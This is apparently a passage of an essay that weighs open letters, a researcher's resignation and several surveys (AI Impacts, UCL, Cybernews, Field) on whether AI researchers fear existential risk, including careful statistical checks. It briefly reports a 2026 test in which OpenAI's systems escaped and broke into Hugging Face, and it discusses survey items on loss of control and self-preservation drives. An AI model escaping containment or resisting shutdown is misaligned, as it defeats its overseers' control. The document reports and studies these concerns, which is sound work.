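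Both men had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the methods behind modern AI. Neither had made his career in AI safety, so the objection that safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried does not apply to them. Both gave reasons from their own research and from watching recent systems improve. But they are only two people, and we hear much more often about famous people who change their minds than about those who do not.

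### One sentence about extinction

At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", along with other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to show them how many others shared it.

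Hinton's name came first on the statement, as AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) noted, and Bengio's came second. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars, economists, physicists and political scientists among the other supporters. Each signer has a label on the statement's page that distinguishes AI scientists from everyone else.

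Of the five statements, this one is the strongest evidence that its signers believe in existential risk, because it is hard to sign sincerely if one thinks the chance of extinction is negligible. It does not show how likely they think extinction is, since someone might reasonably call it a global priority whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%. The statement also proposes no remedy, which made it easy for executives to sign and carry on as before. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy, a question about motives that needs separate treatment.

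Meta was notably absent from the signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Reuters that he and his colleagues had asked many Meta employees to sign. This is rare evidence about people who saw a statement and declined to sign it, though he did not say how many there were. Some may have disagreed with the statement, and others may not have wanted to contradict LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist.

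### LeCun and Ng

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so he is as much an insider as they are. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He has given three main reasons for this view.

LeCun's first argument is that today's language models are much less capable than they seem. They learn mainly from text, and he thinks this gives them a poor grasp of the physical world and little ability to plan. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that such systems were less intelligent than a house cat. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He does expect machines to surpass people eventually, so this argument is about when and how that will happen.

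LeCun's second reason is that intelligence alone does not produce a wish to dominate. People have that wish, he argues, because they evolved as a social species. Engineers would choose the machines' goals, he says, and could build in limits that the machines cannot override. Like Arthur Samuel's reply to Norbert Wiener in 1960, this argument works better against the robots of *R.U.R.* than against Nick Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on any wish to dominate. LeCun replies that the built-in limits would deal with Bostrom's machine too. The disagreement is then over whether engineers can specify the limits correctly.

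LeCun expects safety to come from ordinary engineering. He points out that nobody proved jet engines were safe before building one, and that engineers made them reliable over decades of testing and repair. Worried researchers accept that this works when failures are small enough to learn from, but doubt that it would work for a system that could hide its faults or prevent its own repair.

Andrew Ng's position is simpler, and it has hardened. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, meaning the danger was too remote to work on. In April 2023 he and LeCun held an online discussion against the pause letter. After the extinction statement, he asked its supporters how AI could kill everyone and discussed the question with Hinton, but said he still could not see how it would happen. He also argued that AI would help people deal with other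 threats to their survival, such as pandemics, so slowing it down carries its own risk. In New Delhi in 2026, he called the idea of AI wiping out humanity "ridiculous".

Ng's request for a detailed account of the disaster is reasonable, and vague answers should count against the worriers. But people can know that they would lose to a much stronger chess player without being able to predict the moves that would beat them. The comparison depends on machines becoming that much better than people at planning, which LeCun doubts will happen in the near future.

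Sceptics have organised too. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it. Since there are long lists of signatures on both sides, they don't settle the question.

### The call for a ban

The October 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute also organised, went much further than the pause letter. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for building such systems and broad scientific agreement that developers could do so safely and controllably.

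Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories in its newsletter as a bipartisan coalition and counted over 50,000 signatures. The institute's own count has since reached 134,015.

This is the longest of the five lists and the least informative about the AI field, because anyone could sign it. A journalist who saw only this list might well conclude the outsider claim was correct.

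### Pacing the Frontier

Only employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI could sign "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces their successors, a process I. J. Good described in the 1960s. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The signers wanted governments to have the means to slow development if necessary, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for a stop or a pause.

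The Next Web reported 1,134 signatures at launch in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later put the number at 1,324. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, with 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

The list includes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It also includes many people with ordinary technical jobs, such as data engineers, infrastructure staff, and researchers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Most surveys miss machine learning engineers like these. Other signers include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Many gave no job title, and the most common title, "Member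 of Technical Staff", could mean almost any technical job.

The 70 people who left comments disagree about the danger. An operations manager at Anthropic called the present course "insane and suicidal", while one of her technical colleagues did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. A data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were most likely but took the chance of a catastrophe seriously, and a roboticist at OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Others were more concerned about jobs, democracy, or a few companies gaining too much power. thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter unmistakably shows that many employees are "terrified of what might happen next". The comments support this for some employees but show only that others want the option of slowing AI development.

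The signers' reasons also bear on the fiction claim, because they describe things that happened at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing experiments, and that he did not know where this would end. A colleague wrote that he had written his own code a year earlier but now only gave instructions. A data engineer at Meta cited a test that July in which OpenAI's systems escaped and broke into the company Hugging Face. Signers drew comparisons with seat belts, the first atomic bomb test and the treaty to protect the ozone layer. But one quoted Hassabis on "the foothills of the singularity", and Vinge made the word "singularity" popular. People do not always know what first made them afraid, so such comments cannot rule out an early influence from fiction.

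Some signers were already worried when they entered the industry. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár signed the 2015 letter as a co-founder and a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, and signed in 2026 as employees of Google. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher now at Anthropic, wrote about existential risk before he joined. A defender of the outsider claim could count such people as outsiders who took jobs inside. Moves like these may help to explain why Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, supplied 47% of the signatures. They explain the signatures of pretraining staff and infrastructure engineers at four competing companies only if those people were also worried before they arrived, which the list does not record.

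### What share of Anthropic signed?

For most statements, we cannot say what proportion of any group signed. Anthropic is an exception, because we have estimates of its headcount from before and after the letter. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates 4,747 employees in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which draws on the company's filing with US regulators, gives 5,300 for the end of September.

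533 ÷ 4,747 ≈ 11.2%

533 ÷ 5,300 ≈ 10.1%

Between 10% and 11% of Anthropic's staff had therefore signed by the end of the first day. This is a lot for a public statement about an employer's own industry, and it shows that concern inside the company extends beyond a handful of cranks. The other 89% or so may have been concerned too. Some had probably not seen the letter, some never sign anything, and others may have thought it too weak. If every signer meant it, support for the request among staff could have been anywhere from about 11% to 100%.

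The percentage who signed also depends on which headcount is used. Google's 191 signatories are about 0.1% of its workforce of well over 150,000, but most of those people do not work on AI. Dividing 191 by the staff of Google DeepMind alone would give a much larger percentage.

Signing can also be good for a career. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, while those who objected had no opposing statement to sign. But the 267 anonymous entries suggest that some people expected trouble if their names appeared. The signers asked governments to act first, so the request required little of the companies. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's filing, concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that its business plan depends on automating AI research.

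### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, one of the 533, resigned six weeks later, on 9 September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his announcement, in which he said he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He expected that AI systems could soon hack anything and acquire real power.

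Coxon worked on pretraining, which is about as close to building AI as a job can be, so classified by his work he was a builder and not a safety researcher. Giving up a job at Anthropic is also a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement that the company's chief executive has signed. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

After this announcement, Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He added that the company was "trying its best". The next day, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student, and later helped develop the method of training models on human feedback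 that made chatbots practical. Hubinger and Coxon agree that the danger is serious, but disagree about whether a worried person does more good by staying at the company or leaving it.

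## Large surveys of AI researchers

Unlike an open letter, a survey is sent to a defined group, such as researchers who published at certain conferences, so the answers can at least suggest what share of that group is worried. The first survey to start a public argument about existential risk was small and included no question about risk.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He distrusted an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which drew many of its respondents from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, and he wanted to hear from more eminent researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows his question, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and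 asked when they thought it would arrive. Eighty (41%) answered.

None of the fellows expected superintelligence within the next ten years, while 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing and drawn a conclusion about danger. Bostrom's argument does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon, and a researcher who expects it in 40 years can be very worried about it. Etzioni's figures can also be added up to show that 75% of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually, but that would not mean they were worried either. Etzioni got a higher response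 rate than any of the large surveys described below, but he did not ask about danger.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers directly about the danger. Katja Grace led rounds of its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The first two rounds covered two machine learning conferences, and the later two covered five conferences and a journal.

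*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Respondents had to suppose that someone eventually builds "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

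From 2022, the survey also included a separate question about extinction. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version asks for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome. A third, added in 2023, limits the general question to the next 100 years. Each respondent received one version at random.

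AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median answer to the general extinction question | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
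|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | No such question | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

Answers varied widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. In that round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more.

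The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay the same for years and then jump. In 2023, 47% of those who received the general question gave at least 10%, and the median would have reached 10% if another three in every hundred had done the same.

Combining the three versions gives a steadier comparison. In 2023, about 46.5% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. In 2024, 51% did, and 26% gave at least 25%. If these were random samples, chance alone would rarely produce a rise from 46.5% to 51%. But the response rate also fell by a third, so the people who answered in 2024 may differ from the earlier respondents in other ways.

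Public speakers often simplify the result. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described the median view as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". His description leaves out disempowerment, and nobody knows how respondents divided their 10% between disempowerment and extinction.

If the answers are sincere and the respondents typical, these surveys show that concern is not rare among published AI researchers. They are weaker evidence about the people who build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts team warns that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team uses to compile its list. The answers also date from well before the resignations and security incidents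 of 2026.

### The University College London survey

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) seemed to find the opposite. Their 2026 paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reported that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first among their worries.

The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server since 2020, and e-mailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in June 2024. Their list is broader than AI Impacts' and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, but only 5,318 (5.3% of those invited) finished it. The team analysed 4,260 of the completed responses.

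The 3% figure comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories and could put one answer into as many as three. They placed 3.4% of the answers, or about 126, in the existential risk category.

No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth. Bias received 4.5% and environmental harm 1.3%, but few readers would conclude from this that AI researchers do not care about bias or the environment. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team's article for the research programme Responsible AI UK, answers "Our survey suggests not", but the survey question cannot support that conclusion because it allowed only one worry.

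The 3.4% also leaves out some answers that AI Impacts would count as existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues put human disempowerment in a separate category, although it is half of the AI Impacts question. Several other categories overlap with existential risk too.

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers | Largest possible total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% | 3.4% |
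| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% | 8.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% | 12.0% |

Because one answer can appear in several categories, the first three categories together cover at most 8.4% of the answers, and all five at most 12.0%. Some of these people were not thinking of anything as bad as extinction. Someone who worries about alignment may only mean that a bank's software could make poor loan decisions. But some who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of engineered pandemics. The share whose main worry was existential risk was therefore probably somewhat above 3.4%, but still small.

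Of the researchers who think AGI is inevitable (51% of the sample), 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who do not. Those who think it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared universities with industry. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in companies or government. Those in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, which gives the outsider claim some support. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named environmental harm. The team do not report a gap for existential risk, but with about 126 answers in that category, they could have detected only a large one.

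### How 51% and 3% can both be right

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely an outcome is, while the UCL team asked them for a single main worry. A researcher who gives extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance but worries most about misinformation would be counted in AI Impacts' 51% but not in the UCL team's 3%.

If both surveys described the same 1,000 researchers, 510 would give existential catastrophe a chance of at least 10%, and 34 would name it as their main worry. Even if all 34 were among the 510, the other 476 (93%) would have a different main worry. Using the widest count from the table, 120 would name it, and at least 390 of the 510 (76%) would still have a different main worry.

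People do not usually rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. Most adults know they have a substantial chance of dying of heart disease, but if someone asks what worries them, they talk about money or their children. A sceptic might say that people can't mean much by a 10% chance of losing everything if most of them don't name it as their first worry, but they could believe the number and still name something else.

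The AI Impacts surveys are a better test than this analogy because respondents also rate how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, without giving a probability. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so about the manipulation of public opinion. For two scenarios about powerful AI systems with badly set goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. Misinformation therefore ranks well above runaway machines in both surveys. The results also suggest that nearly half of researchers take runaway machines seriously, although very few rank them first.

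### Criticism of AI Impacts, and the reply

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the way AI Impacts framed its 2023 survey undermines the findings. They say AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hid the researchers' uncertainty and left no room for other ideas of what counts as a risk. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

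The complaint about other risks is only partly fair, since Grace and colleagues also asked about bias, inequality and authoritarian governments. They also share some of the critics' doubts about forecasting. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research but not in forecasting, and warn readers not to treat the answers as a reliable guide to what will happen. This is a serious limitation when estimating the size of the risk, but it matters less for the outsider claim, which is about what researchers believe, even if their worries prove wrong.

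Other critics have questioned the survey's funding. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers objected to the survey's wording and to its funders' links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the research, also fund work on AI safety. That is a good reason to check the methods, which anyone can do because the team have published the questions and the anonymised answers.

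Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She wrote that people underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings, and accepted that her terse report on the 2022 round may have been partly to blame. The number of answers has been one source of confusion. In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, told audiences that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from people's inability to control AI. Only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents had answered that question, mostly because the team gives each respondent a random selection of questions to keep the survey short. Over 90% of those who saw a question answered it.

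Self-selection is a more serious problem. If only a tenth of the people invited took part in 2024, and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The UCL survey has the same weakness, so anyone who dismisses one survey for its low response rate should not rely on the other. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents probably selected themselves to some extent.

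Grace and colleagues took several steps to limit the problem in 2023. They paid participants and said little in the invitation about the survey's subject. They also compared respondents with non-respondents and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. When they asked how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, only 10.3% said a great deal. People who had thought more about the risks did give higher estimates, but there were too few of them to account for the result. In the question about long-run effects, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if that 38% included everyone who had thought a great deal about the social effects, removing them from the survey would lower the share only to 31%.

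*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had come to a Harvard event on the subject, so interest in AI risk did select this sample. They were asked almost the same extinction question as AI researchers were in 2023. Before the event began, their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, since they are more likely to enter the field. These optimists would probably expect AGI earlier than others, but it is less obvious whether they would worry more or less.

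### How the wording changes the answers

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give very different forecasts when asked nearly the same question in two ways. In 2023, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2116. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, do not know why they are 69 years apart.

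The answers about extinction were similarly inconsistent. In 2023, the median probability was 5% that AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, but 10% that it would do so through loss of control, which is only one of the possible ways and so cannot be more probable than all of them together. The shares giving at least 10% were closer, at 47% for the general question and 51% for loss of control. That gap could be chance, but the medians differed in the same way in 2022. Perhaps people find a disaster more believable once someone has described how it would happen.

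The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, found a far larger effect when it asked American college graduates about existential risk from AI. Grace and colleagues report that graduates who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who answered a more ordinary question, a gap like that between 5% and one in 20 million.

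A blank box marked "%" may encourage high answers, because someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely will often type 1 or 5 and seldom 0.0001. Nobody has repeated the experiment on AI researchers. Grace and colleagues think training in mathematics might protect their respondents from this effect, though they accept that a similar one is possible. Until someone tests this, the medians of 5% and 10% are better evidence that researchers do not dismiss the risk than of how large they think it is.

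Questions that don't ask for percentages avoid this difficulty, and the answers still show considerable concern. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked natural language processing researchers whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% of the 327 who took part agreed. Stuart Russell has described the problem of machines that do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 54% of respondents called this problem very important or among the most important in the field. However, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

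The definition of a catastrophe matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds and could revise their views after learning what the others thought. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years if things carried on as they were. A catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so a single very expensive cyberattack might qualify. The result is therefore less alarming than it seems next to those of the AI Impacts surveys.

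### The survey behind a November 2026 headline

On 7 November 2026 the Canadian news site Digital Journal reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI, the most advanced kind. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) presented this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

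The result matches a survey by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Of these, 39.2% wanted to slow down and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, for a total of 54.9%. A quarter preferred to keep the present pace. "Stopping" in the headline version therefore refers to a temporary pause.

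Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, a sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the survey cannot establish that a majority of researchers want to slow down. Playtech does not report how many people Cybernews invited, so readers cannot calculate the response rate.

The larger surveys found less support for slowing down. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, 34% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% chose faster progress. In the UCL survey, four in ten rejected the idea that AI should advance as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed with it (Tech Brew, 2025). Opinion may have shifted by the time Cybernews ran its survey, a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and less than three months after OpenAI's systems broke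 into Hugging Face. Its different question or much smaller sample could also explain the difference.

On other points, the Cybernews survey agrees with the larger ones. More than four in ten respondents gave an AI catastrophe this century a chance of at least 10%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, and nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. Asked to choose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose human misuse of AI, 28.2% chose effects on society such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI systems, several times the UCL team's 3.4%. The events of 2026 may explain some of the increase, but people are also more likely to choose misalignment from a short list than to name it unprompted.

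## Comparing occupations directly

The outsider claim compares occupations, so a good test would ask people in several occupations the same question. The large surveys allow little comparison because most of their respondents work at universities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI safety researchers, academics and people in industry to rate the same nine statements. The survey is small and some of its published figures are confusing, so its results need careful reading.

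### Field's survey

Severin Field ran the survey during a fellowship in AI safety at Cambridge and emailed it to 1,090 people, of whom 111 (10%) answered. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts from LinkedIn, and safety researchers from the fellowship. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship, so they are a narrow selection of their profession.

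To write the statements, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI risk from 42 interviews with AI experts, then reworded the top nine. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for seven of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
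| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

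The first row gives the outsider claim some support. Safety researchers firmly reject the idea that people overstate the risks, while academics and industry staff lean slightly towards agreeing. But a person can call a risk overstated without thinking it small. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and a researcher who puts it at 5% could reasonably think his estimate exaggerated.

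Many respondents seem to have held a middle view like this. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These shares add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

The three groups gave similar answers about whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself. Across the sample, 51% expected that it would, while Yann LeCun denies it. The groups disagreed much more about whether people could always switch off a badly behaved system. Although industry staff had doubts about catastrophe, they were the group least inclined to call safety work a waste of time.

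### Checking the numbers

Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages cannot come from 111 people, because 73 academics would be 65.8% of the sample and 74 would be 66.7%. They do fit a total of 86:

57 ÷ 86 = 66.3% (academics)

14 ÷ 86 = 16.3% (industry)

8 ÷ 86 = 9.3% (safety researchers)

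7 ÷ 86 = 8.1% (other)

Field mentions that only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the question about occupation may have come near the end, and one of the 87 may have skipped it.

The averages also indicate the size of each group. If seven people each choose a whole number, their average must be a multiple of one seventh. All nine averages for safety researchers fit this pattern. For example, 1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, whereas eight people could average 1.50 or 1.63 but nothing in between. Likewise, the industry averages fit 14 people and the academic averages fit 55. These group sizes are inferred, since Field publishes only the percentages and averages.

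With seven people, one answer matters a great deal. If one safety researcher had rated the first statement 5 instead of 1, the group's average would have been 2.14. To see which gaps could be chance, we can use the standard deviation of the whole sample's ratings, 1.19, which measures how widely they varied. The typical gap that chance alone would produce between two groups is then:

1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/55) ≈ 0.48 (safety researchers and academics)

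1.19 × √(1/55 + 1/14) ≈ 0.36 (academics and industry)

The gap between safety researchers and academics is 1.70, more than three times what chance would typically produce. The gap between academics and industry staff is 0.30, which could easily be due to chance. Field's survey is therefore reasonable evidence that safety researchers think differently from the other two groups, but not that industry staff are less worried than academics.

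### Tools and agents

Field found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that people overstate the risks and that humans can always turn the systems off. They tended to want AGI sooner, too. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that advanced systems will develop drives of their own and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

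Respondents who wanted AGI "soon" gave the statement about turning AIs off a much higher average score (3.4) than those who never wanted it built (1.8). Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Field writes that "36" industry professionals preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or 5 of the 14.

Field concludes that experts disagree about the danger partly because they imagine different kinds of machine. This is plausible, since Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener disagreed in much the same way in 1960. But the correlations do not show that experts fall into two camps, because they would look the same if most experts held views between the two extremes. They also do not show which belief came first. Someone may think the risk is small because they see machines as tools, or may already think it small and favor the tool view for that reason.

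### Do sceptics lack knowledge of the arguments?

Field suspects that many sceptics have not encountered the arguments. To gauge this, the survey measured how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each term, or had heard of it but knew nothing more.

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
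| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with different goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Giving AI the aims people would have if wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which programs learn from data | 0% |
| Logistic regression | A standard method for estimating the probability of a category | 2% |
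| Markov random fields | A way to model how many variables depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the smallest average error on training data | 43% |

Field's abstract makes the gap look wider than it was. It reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Since 63% were unfamiliar with it, the other 37% knew at least a little about it, and more than 37% had heard the name.

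People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. More than 40% of these experts were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimisation", although many had probably done it whenever they trained a model. Similarly, 51% expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% expected this without being familiar with "instrumental convergence".

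People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the safety researchers account for some of this gap, because they know the terms and are worried. The seven of them averaged 1.29 on the off-switch question, a total of nine points, so none of them can have agreed. If all seven were familiar with scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to between 21% and 23%. That is still well below 41%, but only three or four people in that group agreed.

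The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. In the conclusion, Field nevertheless describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong. The worry may also come first and lead people to learn about AI safety.

The survey included an experiment that could help distinguish between these explanations. Respondents rated the statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell on machines with the wrong goals, another came from Bill Joy's 2000 essay, and a third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The control group read a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential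 risk.

Answers moved slightly towards concern, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Some objected that Aschenbrenner extended trends on a graph into the future, and one compared this to assuming that transistors could shrink for ever.

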